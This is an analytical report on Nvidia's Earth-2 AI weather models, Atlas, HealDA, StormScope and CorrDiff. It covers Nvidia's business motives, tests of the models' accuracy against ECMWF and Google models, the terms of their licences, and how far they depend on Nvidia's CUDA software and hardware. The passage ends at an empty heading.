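Nvidia's accounts don't show what it spends on Earth-2, because Nvidia reports all its research and development, from chips to weather models, on a single line. A public budget for one family of models would be surprising. According to the October 2025 filing, even the chief executive reviews expenses for the company as a whole and doesn't regularly receive them for each of its two divisions.

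At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the 3,450 GPU-hours used to train FourCastNet would cost about $10,000. Failed experiments, data storage and larger models would add a lot to this, and salaries would probably cost more than the computing. If 100 people worked on Earth-2 at $500,000 each, the team would cost $50 million a year, or less than 0.3% of Nvidia's research and development budget. The team size and salaries are invented, but the cost would have to be many times higher to take up a noticeable share of the budget.

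At that price, Nvidia's managers may never have had to make a detailed business case for its weather work. The spending is small enough that the company could have several motives at once, including some that would not justify a programme costing billions.

### Other possible motives

Nvidia may be responding to competition from China. The Decoder reports that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot release nearly all their weights for free, and that DeepSeek had reportedly trained a new model entirely on chips from Huawei, a Chinese rival of Nvidia. If such models became the standard, more developers might move to Huawei's chips, particularly in China. Open models that Nvidia has tuned for its own hardware would give developers a reason to keep using Nvidia's chips.

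Huang told Axios that Chinese models were excellent and that American companies should be free to use them. Nvidia can welcome Chinese models that run on its GPUs and still worry about ones that run best on Huawei's chips, which is consistent with its warning to investors about competitors' platforms.

Nvidia has also made a political case for open models. After the release of Kimi K3, it and Microsoft led an open letter in which they cited the need to keep the United States competitive. Fortune (2026) noted that wider use of open models could also increase sales of Nvidia's chips.

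All of this applies mainly to language models. In weather, the equivalent worry would be that forecasters move to Google's TPUs, but no executive gives that as a reason in the statements above.

Scientific reputation and recruitment are a more plausible motive for weather than for most of the other model families. Researchers like to publish, and a company that lets them work on an important public problem may find it easier to hire them. Catanzaro came close to saying this when he said that open releases keep Nvidia's researchers connected to the wider community. He also described Nvidia as a company of volunteers, where teams largely choose what to work on and get more resources if they collaborate. In such a company, a weather project could start because a few scientists wanted to do it, and FourCastNet, a collaboration with academic researchers, looks like an example. However, Huang announced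 the original Earth-2 supercomputer himself, so the interest did not come only from the researchers.

Selling to governments is the motive that best connects Nvidia's weather models to its business. In his letter to shareholders, Huang wrote that the company's "sovereign AI" business, or AI that countries build for themselves, had more than tripled to over $30 billion in the last financial year. That is about 14% of Nvidia's revenue. He also argued that open models let countries keep their data within their borders. In its annual report, Nvidia writes that "enterprises, sovereigns, and startups" can use its open models to develop and run applications on its platform.

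Weather forecasting suits this pitch. Most countries have a national weather service, often a public body, and a forecast is easy for a minister to understand. Pritchard's remark about sovereignty was aimed at the same customers. A free weather model could help a salesperson persuade a government to buy a national AI system, even if the weather service used only a small part of it.

But in his letter, Huang mentioned researchers in Japan, France, Sweden, India and Israel who are building national models, and wrote of AI that reflects a country's language, culture and values. None of his examples are about weather. A government that buys thousands of GPUs for a national language model can run Earth-2 on a few of them, so its weather service could get a new forecasting system while Nvidia sold hardly any more chips.

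## How do the Earth-2 models work, and how accurate are they?

A national weather service has little reason to run Earth-2 unless its forecasts are at least as good as the service's current ones. Most of the evidence of their accuracy comes from Nvidia's own researchers, who ran the models from past dates and compared the results with the weather that followed. This is a standard test, but it leaves out some problems of live forecasting, such as late observations.

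### How to score a range of forecasts

An ensemble produces a range of values, so its score has to reflect both how close the members came and how widely they spread. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = average distance from the members to the observation − half the average distance between members

Suppose an ensemble has two members that forecast 10°C and 14°C, and the temperature turns out to be 12°C. Each member is wrong by 2°C, so the first term is 2. The second term is half the average distance between two members picked at random, where the same member can be picked twice. That distance is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is 2 and the second term is 1. The score is 2 − 1 = 1.

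A single forecast of 14°C would also be wrong by 2°C, but it has no spread to subtract, so it scores 2. Lower scores are better, and the ensemble scores better because its range allowed for the temperature that occurred. But a forecaster can't improve the score just by widening the range, since members at 2°C and 22°C would score 5.

Nvidia's researchers scored Atlas, the model behind Earth-2 Medium Range, with a "fair" version of CRPS that never compares a member with itself. In the example, the distance between members is then always 4, and the score is 2 − 2 = 0, even though both forecasts missed. The fair version estimates what a very large ensemble from the same model would score, so it only makes sense as an average over many forecasts. The Atlas tests used 56 members, and with that many, the two versions subtract amounts that differ by less than 2%.

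### How Atlas forecasts the next six hours

Atlas works in six-hour steps. Each step begins with 75 variables at every point of a 721 × 1,440 grid, or about 78 million numbers (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, 2026). The variables include wind, temperature and humidity at 13 levels of the atmosphere.

The program first shrinks each map to 181 × 360 points, which leaves about 4.9 million numbers. This removes features smaller than about 100 kilometres, but most of those would be lost anyway, because nobody can reliably predict features smaller than about 70 kilometres six hours ahead.

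A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then predicts how the coarse map will change. It divides the map into 10,920 patches and can use information from any patch to predict any other. It also receives the map from six hours earlier, which made long forecasts more stable.

Atlas starts from the present weather map and moves towards the change over the next six hours in a series of small adjustments, adding random noise along the way. Nvidia trained the network on mixtures of real maps from ERA5, the changes that followed them and noise, so that it learned which adjustment leads from each mixture towards the real change. Different noise produces a different but plausible change, so repeating a forecast with new noise creates an ensemble.

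The predicted change still lacks detail, so a second network, the decoder, combines it with the full-resolution map of current conditions and estimates the change at all 721 × 1,440 points. If it is 8°C in Hamburg now and the decoder estimates a change of −1.5°C, the forecast for six hours later is 6.5°C. Atlas then repeats the process from the new map, and 60 six-hour steps make a 15-day forecast.

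Developers of image generators usually also train a network to do the shrinking. Kossaifi and colleagues tried that and got competitive forecasts for the first 12 hours, but after that the errors grew faster than with simple shrinking. They argue that standard components, if large enough, can replace designs made specially for weather. Atlas has 4.2 billion parameters in its two networks but still runs on a single GPU.

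### Atlas against ECMWF and GenCast

Kossaifi and colleagues ran 15-day forecasts from 28 dates in 2020. They compared Atlas with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and Google's GenCast. They also built three versions of Atlas that produce randomness in different ways. Atlas-SI, the one that starts from the present map, did best overall.

Atlas had its largest lead over ECMWF in wind near the ground, where its CRPS was nearly 50% lower at the start and stayed more than 10% lower for six days. It was also ahead up to day 15 in temperature and humidity about 1.5 kilometres above sea level.

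For Z500, the lead disappeared after about 12 days. Z500 is the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly half its value at sea level. Forecasters watch it because it shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather.

The early gains probably overstate the difference a weather service would notice. Atlas started from ERA5, which the researchers also used as the record of the actual weather, so by that measure Atlas began with no error. ECMWF's forecasts started from its own initial conditions. Gupta and colleagues show in *HealDA* how much the choice of record can matter. For temperature near the ground one day ahead, ECMWF's ensemble scored 0.41°C against ERA5 but 0.30°C against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather. At five days the scores were closer, at 0.61°C and 0.55°C.

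ERA5 also has an advantage in timing. The Atlas forecasts started at midnight UTC, and ERA5's data for that hour uses observations made up to nine hours later, which would not be available in time for a live forecast. Gupta and colleagues warn that such differences can shift a model's apparent accuracy by 12 hours or more.

The comparison with GenCast is fairer, because both models started from ERA5. Atlas-SI was more accurate on most variables for about the first week of the forecast. After that, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance with only 28 start dates. A second version of Atlas roughly matched GenCast but did worse on Z500. A third, which Nvidia trained directly on CRPS, did worse than GenCast for the first two days and better around days eight to ten.

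In January, Nvidia announced that Medium Range outperforms GenCast on the most common forecasting variables. The test supports that claim for the first week of the forecast. In the test, Atlas-SI's ensemble members were slightly too close together, which makes its forecasts a little overconfident, while GenCast's were often too far apart at longer range.

Kossaifi and colleagues also tested Atlas and GenCast on tropical cyclones, running 32 ensemble members for each of the 46 storms of 2020 that lasted at least a week. The models predicted the storms' positions about equally well for the first 80 hours, and Atlas did better after that. Their errors in wind strength were similar for six days, and then GenCast did slightly better.

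Hurricane Eta struck Nicaragua in November 2020 and then swung east, and many more Atlas members than GenCast members predicted the turn. For Storm Dennis, which hit Britain in February 2020, the researchers show two Atlas members that captured its rapid strengthening two to four days ahead. By day five, the predicted winds over Wales were slightly too weak. The researchers picked these storms as illustrations, so the 46-storm average is better evidence.

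### What the Atlas test left out

Kossaifi and colleagues chose GenCast as the comparison for Atlas because they considered it the strongest public model trained on similar data. They did not test Atlas against two newer models, Google DeepMind's FGN and the AIFS ensemble that ECMWF already runs every day. They suggested training Atlas further on ECMWF's operational data before making those comparisons, and recommended testing years other than 2020, particularly for extreme weather.

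After the paper appeared, Google made its cyclone model open in August 2026 (Google DeepMind, *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, 2026) and launched WeatherNext 3 in September (Google, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026).

The researchers also did not compare Atlas with FourCastNet 3, an earlier global model from Nvidia. A rectangular grid distorts the globe because its points crowd together near the poles. FourCastNet 3 avoids this with mathematics designed for a sphere, which describes a weather map as a sum of waves around the globe, much as an engineer can break a sound into tones. Nvidia trained it to minimise CRPS, with an extra term to keep the maps sharp. Like the CRPS version of Atlas, it produces ensemble members that are too close together. Gupta and colleagues say its ensembles are more accurate than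 ECMWF's when it starts from conventional initial conditions. They also used it for most of their own tests, which provide a comparison with Atlas.

### HealDA: from observations to a starting point

HealDA, the model behind Earth-2 Global Data Assimilation, can supply the initial conditions for Atlas and FourCastNet 3. Nvidia released it in March 2026, seven weeks after Atlas.

HealDA takes in each measurement separately, along with its location, time and instrument type. A small network for each type of instrument converts the measurements into a common format. HealDA then combines the measurements within each cell of a global grid of 49,152 equal-area cells, each about 100 kilometres across. Many cells have few measurements or none, so a transformer uses information from the rest of the globe to fill the gaps. The result is an estimate of 74 variables in every cell.

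HealDA takes less than a second on one GPU to produce a starting point for a forecast. ECMWF needs about an hour on roughly 1,800 computers to prepare the starting points for its ensemble. But HealDA's time doesn't include the wait for observations, which run from 21 hours before the moment it describes to three hours after it.

HealDA also doesn't make a country fully independent. According to Nvidia's documentation, HealDA's microwave measurements come from American and European satellites. In the tests, the observations came from an archive that NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, had thinned with its own data assimilation software. A weather service would need similar data every day.

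HealDA's estimates are less accurate than conventional ones. For Z500, its typical difference from ERA5 in 2022 was about 5 metres, compared with 2.5 metres for ECMWF's operational initial conditions. Higher up, its errors in wind and temperature were 50% to 100% larger than ECMWF's. The two systems' errors were much closer near the ground.

To see how much this affects forecasts, Gupta and colleagues ran FourCastNet 3 from 128 start times in 2022, once with HealDA and once with ERA5. The forecasts with HealDA lost up to 12 to 18 hours of lead time, so a five-day forecast could be about as accurate as an ERA5 forecast for five and a half days or slightly more. The loss was about 12 hours for Microsoft's Aurora and 18 to 24 hours for FengWu, another AI model.

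The HealDA paper calls this loss modest, but it also equates a 24-hour improvement with about a decade of traditional model development. By that measure, the loss equals five to ten years of progress. A country with access to good conventional initial conditions would probably get better forecasts by using those.

The same paper gives scores for HealDA combined with each of Nvidia's global models. The table shows CRPS against ERA5 for 2022, with Z500 converted to metres.

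| Forecast | Z500, 1 day | Z500, 5 days | Temperature near ground, 1 day | Temperature near ground, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 2.4 m | 11.7 m | 0.41°C | 0.61°C |
| HealDA with Atlas | 3.6 m | 14.4 m | 0.43°C | 0.69°C |
| HealDA with FourCastNet 3 | 3.7 m | 14.1 m | 0.39°C | 0.64°C |

ECMWF's ensemble is ahead on every measure except one-day temperature forecasts, where FourCastNet 3 has a small lead. That lead depends on using ERA5 as the record. When Gupta and colleagues scored each system against its own estimate of the weather, both got 0.30°C.

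In January, Nvidia said that HealDA with Medium Range gives the most skilful forecasts of any open system that uses only AI, but the table doesn't support that. FourCastNet 3, which is also open, did slightly better than Atlas in three of the four columns, and it also scored better in the paper on temperature higher in the atmosphere. The differences are small, but a user who starts from HealDA has no clear reason to prefer Atlas.

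Gupta and colleagues traced the main problem to overfitting, meaning HealDA did much better on the years it trained on than on new ones. The errors were largest in weather patterns a thousand kilometres or more across. Twenty years contain only about 7,300 days, and each day has only a few patterns that large, so the network can memorise them instead of learning a general rule. The researchers think more training data would help most.

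HealDA works fairly well when instruments fail. During long gaps in the 2022 microwave measurements, errors rose by only 5% to 10% for most variables, though by more for Z500. Unlike a conventional system, HealDA has no previous forecast to use when measurements are missing.

### StormScope: predicting the next satellite image

StormScope, the model behind Earth-2 Nowcasting, predicts the next satellite and radar images directly from earlier ones. A physics-based model needs initial conditions that include the wind, temperature and humidity inside storms. Satellites and radar don't measure these directly, and estimating them from the images takes time and introduces errors. When predicting only a few hours ahead, a forecaster can often do without full initial conditions.

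In *Learning Accurate Storm-Scale Evolution from Observations* (2026), Pathak, Abbas and colleagues trained the model on satellite images of the United States from 2018 to 2023 and radar images from 2020 to 2023. The satellite images cover eight wavelengths, from visible light to infrared. Infrared shows how cold the cloud tops are, and very cold tops are a sign of tall storm clouds.

StormScope starts from random noise and removes it in 100 steps, using the recent images as a guide, until a plausible next satellite image remains. Models that work this way are called diffusion models. A second network then predicts the radar image from earlier radar data and the new satellite image. The satellite network doesn't need radar, so a country with few radars could still train and use it.

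The researchers built two versions. One forecasts up to two hours ahead in ten-minute steps, using only observations. The other forecasts up to 12 hours ahead in hourly steps and also uses data from GFS, the American physics-based global forecast, because large-scale winds affect where storms form and move. The researchers suggest that an AI model could provide this data instead.

The researchers compared the hourly version with HRRR, a physics-based storm model covering the United States that starts a new forecast every hour. Both models made forecasts from 360 start times spread over 2024. The researchers compared the share of rainy points within areas 18 or 42 kilometres wide, because a point-by-point score would count a slightly misplaced storm as two errors, one for predicting rain where none fell and one for missing rain where it did fall.

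StormScope did better than HRRR on light and moderate rain for the first three hours. The paper is inconsistent about later hours. Its introduction reports a statistically significant lead for up to four hours and comparable accuracy for six, while its results section reports a clear lead for three hours and competitive accuracy for five.

StormScope also had a better CRPS, a measure of error in probabilistic forecasts, than HRRR. Each HRRR run produces a single forecast, so the researchers made an ensemble from the latest run and four earlier ones, up to four hours old. A physics-based ensemble of five up-to-date forecasts would probably have been harder to beat. StormScope's ensemble was overconfident and tended to overestimate the chance of rain.

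A single forecast can mislead. On 15 May 2024, for example, storms over the central United States merged into one large system, but only one of three StormScope ensemble members had them merging within six hours. HRRR predicted the merger. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that the successful member's close match with reality could be a coincidence.

The researchers compared the two-hour version of StormScope mainly with pySTEPS, a program that mostly moves existing rain along its current path. They tested 250 start times with heavy rain. Both methods performed poorly at a single six-kilometre grid point, but over larger areas StormScope was noticeably better after the first 20 minutes. Because the researchers had not tested it against the best AI systems for radar, they did not claim that it was the most accurate method for the first two hours.

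Pathak and colleagues later revised the paper under the title *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, with co-authors from NOAA, and added a stronger test. They compared StormScope with WoFS, a physics-based ensemble for severe storms, on forecasts up to three hours ahead from March to August 2025. They scored each forecast by dividing the number of correct predictions of heavy rain by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. StormScope scored higher in 863 of 918 forecasts (94%), WoFS scored higher in 33, and 22 were ties.

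The researchers first corrected WoFS's known tendency to predict too much heavy rain, so StormScope didn't win simply because of it. They also compared StormScope with NowcastNet, another AI system. A tornado struck St. Louis on 16 May 2025. NowcastNet's forecast from 110 minutes earlier misplaced the storm by about 100 kilometres, while the StormScope and WoFS forecasts were similar to each other.

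These results largely support Nvidia's claim that StormScope can outperform physics-based models on short-term rain, at least in the United States and for about three hours. But the revised tests use a three-kilometre grid, while the radar versions listed on Nvidia's documentation page *earth2studio.models.px.StormScopeMRMS* use a six-kilometre one, so someone who downloads one of these versions may not get the same accuracy.

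### The European version

Nvidia released a European version on 27 July 2026. According to Nvidia's *PhysicsNeMo Checkpoints* (2026), it predicts 16 channels from the newest Meteosat satellites in ten-minute steps, with detail down to two kilometres directly below the satellite. Its inputs are the previous six images, the terrain and the position of the sun. One variant covers Europe, and another a larger area that includes the Middle East and Africa.

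The European version predicts only satellite images, so a weather service that wants rainfall amounts would have to derive them from the clouds or add a radar model. Nvidia trained it on data from November 2024 to May 2026, which includes only one summer, the season when thunderstorms are most common over much of Europe. The American version was trained on six years of satellite images. Nvidia set aside October 2024 for testing the European version, but its documentation gives no accuracy scores. The American version's scores may not apply, because the European version uses a different satellite, has a shorter training period and covers another climate.

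### CorrDiff: adding local detail

CorrDiff sharpens a coarse forecast in two stages. First, a network predicts a blurry average of all the detailed maps that could fit the coarse one. A diffusion model then adds a random but plausible correction, such as the exact position of a band of rain. NVIDIA Research lists a version for the continental United States from February 2025 and says that CorrDiff can also create variables that the coarse forecast lacks. But it can't fix a bad forecast, so if the coarse model has a storm arriving a day late, the detailed map will too. *Score-based diffusion nowcasting of GOES imagery* (2025) compares three kinds of diffusion model at predicting infrared satellite images, and the CorrDiff approach worked best. Its typical error was one to two degrees smaller than those of an older type of neural network, a forecast that assumed nothing would change, and the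 other two diffusion models. But predicting satellite images is a different task from sharpening a forecast, so the result is only weak evidence of the accuracy of the model that Nvidia offers.

### Outside tests and live use

In *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), another group started AI forecasting models from ERA5, from GFS's conventional initial conditions and, for some models, from HealDA. Forecasts started from HealDA generally had larger errors than those started from ERA5, which agrees with Nvidia's own results.

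Forecasts started from GFS's initial conditions were also generally worse than those started from ERA5. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from starting a model with initial conditions that differ from those it trained on, whether or not AI produced them. The group developed a method for adapting initial conditions to each forecasting model, which substantially reduced the extra error for both GFS and HealDA. This also matters for Atlas, because ERA5 comes out too late for live forecasting and a weather service would have to start Atlas from other initial conditions.

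A team at Colorado State University spent several months training and deploying a version of StormScope that predicts hail in Colorado and Wyoming, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Colorado State University and Nvidia partner to extend severe storm prediction*. StormScope has therefore been used live as well as tested on past data, but this was not an independent test because Nvidia staff worked on the project.

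In October 2026, Nvidia and the data company Earthmover described a live demonstration of the European version in Earthmover's *NVIDIA: Building a Low-Latency Earth-2 Nowcasting Pipeline with Earthmover*. They fed the model new Meteosat images and published forecasts for the next two hours in ten-minute steps, aiming to shorten the time between a new image and a usable forecast. They found that downloading the images, preparing them and delivering the results can cause substantial delays even when the model is fast. To judge the model's accuracy, forecasters would need to save the live predictions and compare them with what happened, preferably over at least one full summer.

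## How open are the models, and do they run on other companies' chips?

Nvidia gains little from a free weather model if people run it on AMD or Google chips. A weather service that builds its daily forecasts on Earth-2 needs to know whether Nvidia could withdraw the models and how much work it would take to move them to other hardware.

### What Nvidia has released

Running a model takes only its weights and a program that loads them, but retraining it also takes the training code and data. Nvidia publishes the weights of Atlas, the global model behind Earth-2 Medium Range, and of StormScope, the model behind Earth-2 Nowcasting. It also offers older models, including StormCast, which forecasts storms over the United States hour by hour on a three-kilometre grid, and DLESyM, which simulates the atmosphere and ocean for outlooks weeks or months ahead. Earth2Studio can run all four of these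 models.

The table shows what Nvidia states on the models' download pages.

| Model | Licence for the weights | Permitted or intended use | Main training data | Training code named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | NVIDIA Open Model License | Commercial and non-commercial | ERA5 | None |
| StormScope (European version) | OpenMDW 1.1 | Commercial and non-commercial | Meteosat images | None |
| StormCast | Apache 2.0 | Commercial and non-commercial | ERA5 and HRRR | PhysicsNeMo |
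| DLESyM | NVIDIA Community Model License | Research and development only | ERA5 | None |

The training data is the most open part of the models. Nvidia trained Atlas on a 16-terabyte selection from ERA5, according to its model page, and Earth2Studio can fetch ERA5 from several archives. For the European StormScope, Nvidia used 25 terabytes of processed images from EUMETSAT, the European satellite agency. Outsiders can look up what data these models were trained on, which is rarely possible with a language model.

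It is less clear whether Nvidia has released the training code for every model. Nvidia's introduction to Earth2Studio refers users of the Earth-2 models to PhysicsNeMo, its training library, for "training recipes", the scripts and settings that produce a model. Nvidia's page for StormCast does the same, but the pages for Atlas and the European StormScope mention only software for running them. A team that wants to retrain Atlas would first need to check that PhysicsNeMo contains the full recipe.

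Other Earth-2 models have clearer instructions. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) links to its code in Makani, another public Nvidia repository. Nvidia's guide *Generative Correction Diffusion Model (CorrDiff) for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* covers CorrDiff, which adds local detail to a coarse forecast. The full model takes thousands of GPU-hours to train, so Nvidia also provides a small one that takes about ten hours on its A100 chips. The small model is only for educational use, and Nvidia warns against using its predictions in real applications.

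Nvidia can also change a model's label without changing its licence. In June 2025, Nvidia's catalogue listed StormCast as "for research and development only", though the model's licence was already Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The label couldn't override the licence, so it was probably a warning that the model wasn't ready.

### What the licences allow, and what Nvidia can take back

Nvidia releases Atlas under the NVIDIA Open Model License, which it last revised in October 2025 (Nvidia, 2025). Users may run the model commercially, modify it, sell it and pass it on without paying. They own their modified versions, and Nvidia claims no ownership of the forecasts. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence and a notice naming Nvidia.

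The licence is perpetual, but it ends if users sue anyone for patent or copyright infringement over the model, even in a counterclaim. It also ends if they disable a "guardrail" without replacing it with a similar one. Nvidia's definition of a guardrail includes any technical limitation. The clause makes most sense for language models, which developers train to refuse dangerous requests. It isn't obvious what would count as a guardrail in Atlas, which produces maps of wind and temperature.

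Another clause, which matters more to a weather service, lets Nvidia change the licence at any time to comply with laws and regulations. Users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model. If the United States tightened its export rules, for example, Nvidia could pass the new restrictions on to foreign weather services that already had the model. The clause doesn't let Nvidia start charging simply to make money.

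The licence requires users to obey US export controls and sanctions. Disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, where Nvidia has its headquarters. Users must also cover Nvidia's losses if a third party makes a claim over their use of the model, which some public bodies may find hard to accept.

For the European StormScope, Nvidia chose OpenMDW 1.1, a much shorter licence from the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), a request to the Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source licences, includes the licence's text. Users may "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" and need only keep the licence and existing notices with any copies they distribute. They lose their rights if they sue over infringement, unless they are responding to a lawsuit that someone else started. OpenMDW has no clauses on guardrails,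 updates, export controls or courts, although export law applies regardless of the licence.

The lawyer Pamela Chestek objected to a paragraph of the licence that makes users solely responsible for clearing other people's rights in the model. In *For Approval*, Chestek (2026) argued that a company facing a lawsuit could claim that a user had failed in this duty and cancel the licence. Users also can't clear rights in training data that they know nothing about. The risk looks smaller for the European StormScope than for a language model trained on text from across the internet, because Nvidia names the satellite and terrain data it used.

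In May 2026, Nvidia promised to use OpenMDW for future releases in four model families, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Earth-2 was not one of them, but the European StormScope got the licence two months later. Atlas still has the older licence, according to a later copy of its page, which adds a second, much faster version of the model.

Nvidia's own licences have changed too. The termination clause in the June 2024 version covered lawsuits but not guardrails (Nvidia, 2024). In April 2026, Nvidia published a separate licence that drops the guardrail and update clauses and describes the permission as irrevocable, though users still lose it if they sue over infringement (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia could remove most of the legal uncertainty about Atlas by moving it to that licence or to OpenMDW.

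But a generous licence doesn't make a model fully open. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains that OpenMDW sets out people's rights to whatever a developer shares, but doesn't require the developer to share the training code or data. It also reports a May 2026 survey of 68 AI models, in which the analyst Stephen O'Grady found that 40 were not closed but none qualified as open-source AI. "Open weights" is therefore a safer description of Atlas than "open-source", the term used in the news reports.

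### The packaged versions

Nvidia also offers some of its weather models in packages called NIMs, short for Nvidia Inference Microservices. A NIM combines a model with server software so that other programs can send it requests. To install the FourCastNet NIM, a user needs an Nvidia account and a digital key. The NIM for SFNO, an earlier global model, comes under Nvidia's AI Product Agreement instead of an open licence. On the catalogue page for a CorrDiff NIM covering the United States, Nvidia describes the package as "ready for commercial use" and asks visitors to subscribe to NVIDIA AI Enterprise, its paid software collection.

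Nvidia has stricter terms for some downloadable models. One Nvidia agreement allows production use only through a NIM and a paid subscription, with an exception for certain desktop graphics cards. Neither the Atlas licence nor OpenMDW has this condition, so a weather service can put weights released under either into daily use without subscribing.

Subscribers probably pay mostly for convenience, since Earth2Studio also runs SFNO and CorrDiff. Still, the packages let Nvidia earn money directly from weather software, as well as from chips. Nvidia's accounts don't show how much the packages bring in.

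### Why Nvidia supports other developers' models

PhysicsNeMo and Earth2Studio handle different parts of the work. Developers use PhysicsNeMo to train models of physical systems, including weather, airflow and heat. Nvidia calls it open-source and freely available, and Ecosyste.ms lists its licence as Apache 2.0. It can spread training over many GPUs with a few lines of code, and Nvidia describes its purpose as "maximizing the power of NVIDIA GPUs".

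Earth2Studio is a toolkit for running finished models. It downloads current weather data, runs the forecast, saves it and can score it afterwards. In Nvidia's examples, the code to run its own FourCastNet 3 is almost the same as the code to run ECMWF's AIFS or Google's GraphCast. The toolkit also runs FuXi, Microsoft's Aurora and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, among others. Its Apache 2.0 licence doesn't cover the models, so users must follow each model's own licence, and some developers forbid commercial use.

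Nvidia says the toolkit's mission is "to enable everyone to build, research and explore" AI weather and climate science. It doesn't say what it gains by helping people use competitors' models, but the benefit may be chip sales. If a forecaster chooses ECMWF's model over Atlas, Nvidia can still sell the GPU that runs it.

Nvidia's installation guide, *Install*, recommends an Nvidia GPU with at least 40 gigabytes of memory for most models and names four of the company's cards as examples. Since version 0.14, the default installation has been set up for CUDA 13. A newcomer who follows the instructions will therefore end up with an Nvidia system whichever model they choose. Supporting every popular model is a safer way to sell chips than relying on Atlas to stay ahead of the others.

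The toolkit also makes it easier to stop using Nvidia's models. A forecaster can test Atlas against AIFS on last month's weather and switch by changing a few lines of code.

### Which parts need CUDA

On the Atlas page, Nvidia lists three generations of its own chips as compatible hardware (Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell) and describes its AI models as "designed and/or optimized" for Nvidia systems. This doesn't prove that Atlas requires Nvidia chips. The list isn't exhaustive, since Nvidia tested Atlas on the L40S, a chip from a fourth generation. Nvidia also says that its hardware makes the model faster, but it is comparing its hardware with ordinary processors, not with other companies' AI chips.

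Atlas runs on PyTorch, a free framework that most AI researchers use. A PyTorch program describes calculations, such as multiplying two arrays, and PyTorch carries them out using software for the chip present, such as CUDA on an Nvidia GPU or ROCm, AMD's equivalent, on an AMD GPU. The installation guide for Earth2Studio gives no specific hardware requirements and says that many features should work wherever PyTorch does. However, individual models need extra libraries that can cause problems on other chips.

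Atlas and StormScope both need a library called NATTEN, which implements neighbourhood attention. A standard transformer relates every patch of the map to every other, which means 100 million pairs on a map of 100 by 100 patches. Neighbourhood attention relates each patch only to those around it, so a window of seven by seven patches reduces the total to 490,000 pairs. Atlas uses this method in its decoder.

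The saving in time depends on small programs, called kernels, that tell the chip how to do this calculation. According to Hugging Face's *NATTEN*, the fast kernels run only on CUDA, with separate ones for Hopper and Blackwell chips. NATTEN's developers dropped support for AMD chips and ordinary processors in version 0.20. They kept Flex Attention, a slower route written purely in PyTorch, which NATTEN's installation page offers to people who can't install the fast kernels, if their device supports it. Atlas may well run on an AMD chip this way, but a user would have to try it to find out.

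HealDA, the model that turns observations into a starting point for a forecast, is more closely tied to Nvidia's chips. All the data assimilation models in Earth2Studio require CuPy and cuDF, which Nvidia's guide describes as "CUDA-dependent libraries". CuPy does arithmetic on arrays, and cuDF handles tables, such as lists of measurements. A programmer could probably replace both without retraining the neural network, but would have to rewrite the code that prepares the observations.

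FourCastNet 3 should be easier to run on other companies' chips. It uses torch-harmonics, a library for calculations on a sphere, and Nvidia recommends the CUDA extensions only "for best performance". Nvidia says the library also supports ordinary processors.

Nvidia's newest models may therefore be harder than its older ones to move to other companies' chips. Nvidia did not necessarily intend this, since NATTEN is a separate open-source project whose developers decided which chips to support. But Nvidia had little reason to look for an alternative that ran equally well on AMD's chips.

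### Runs on AMD and Intel chips

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, has shown that several weather models run on its hardware. They include two of Nvidia's own, StormCast and CorrDiff, which run on AMD's Instinct data-centre chips. *High-Resolution Weather Forecasting with StormCast on AMD Instinct GPU Accelerators* (Pihajoki, 2026) covers StormCast, and AMD has also published step-by-step instructions for running CorrDiff. In these cases, Nvidia has paid to develop software that helps its competitor sell hardware.

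*Running SOTA AI-based Weather Forecasting models on AMD Instinct* (Tsabadze, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the work involved, though for other developers' models. The team ran Pangu-Weather, Google's GenCast and Microsoft's Aurora on AMD's MI300X, using versions of the AI frameworks that AMD supports. They had to change the software only for Pangu-Weather, whose launch program offered a choice between an ordinary processor and Nvidia's CUDA, so they added AMD's ROCm as an option. They called the process "very straightforward". AMD has an interest in saying so, but they also published the code for others to check. They did not report how fast the models ran.

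Nvidia has also added an outside model, ORBIT-2, to Earth2Studio. ORBIT-2 sharpens coarse rainfall maps, and AMD's *ORBIT-2 based Weather and Climate Downscaling and Downscaled Global Forecasts* explains how to run it on Instinct chips.

*Porting a Climate Emulator to Aurora* describes moving Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's SFNO to Aurora, a supercomputer with Intel GPUs that shares its name with Microsoft's model. Much of the work was removing code that depended on Nvidia chips. The revised program detects the hardware and selects the matching software, including the software the chips use to exchange data during training. These changes don't alter the models themselves, but someone has to find every such dependency in the code.

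Nobody appears to have published a run of Atlas, StormScope or HealDA on AMD chips, Google's TPUs or ordinary processors, so there are no speeds to compare. AMD's work on StormCast and CorrDiff is encouraging, but StormCast is poor evidence about Atlas because it uses an older type of network that doesn't need NATTEN.

### What slower chips would cost

A weather service may be able to use a much slower chip. Nvidia reports that SFNO can simulate a year in 13 minutes on one RTX A6000, a workstation card. At that rate, a 15-day forecast takes about 32 seconds. On a chip ten times slower, it would take a little over five minutes, which is still quick enough for daily use.

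The answer is different for an ensemble, because fifty forecasts would take about 27 minutes on the Nvidia card and four and a half hours on the slower chip. The service could match the Nvidia card's time by splitting the forecasts across ten slower chips, but this would save money only if each cost less than a tenth as much to buy and run. The tenfold difference in speed is hypothetical, and the real one could be much smaller. AMD's fastest chips might even be faster than an old Nvidia workstation card.

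According to Nvidia's *Gen AI Super-Resolution Accelerates Weather Prediction with Scalable, Low-Compute Models*, improvements in PhysicsNeMo and Earth2Studio made CorrDiff more than 50 times faster than its baseline in both training and inference. Some of that gain would probably survive a move to AMD, because avoiding unnecessary calculations helps on any chip, but gains from kernels written for Nvidia's hardware would be lost. Someone would have to test CorrDiff on both makes of chip to find out how much of the speed-up carries over.

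### How dependent would a weather service be?

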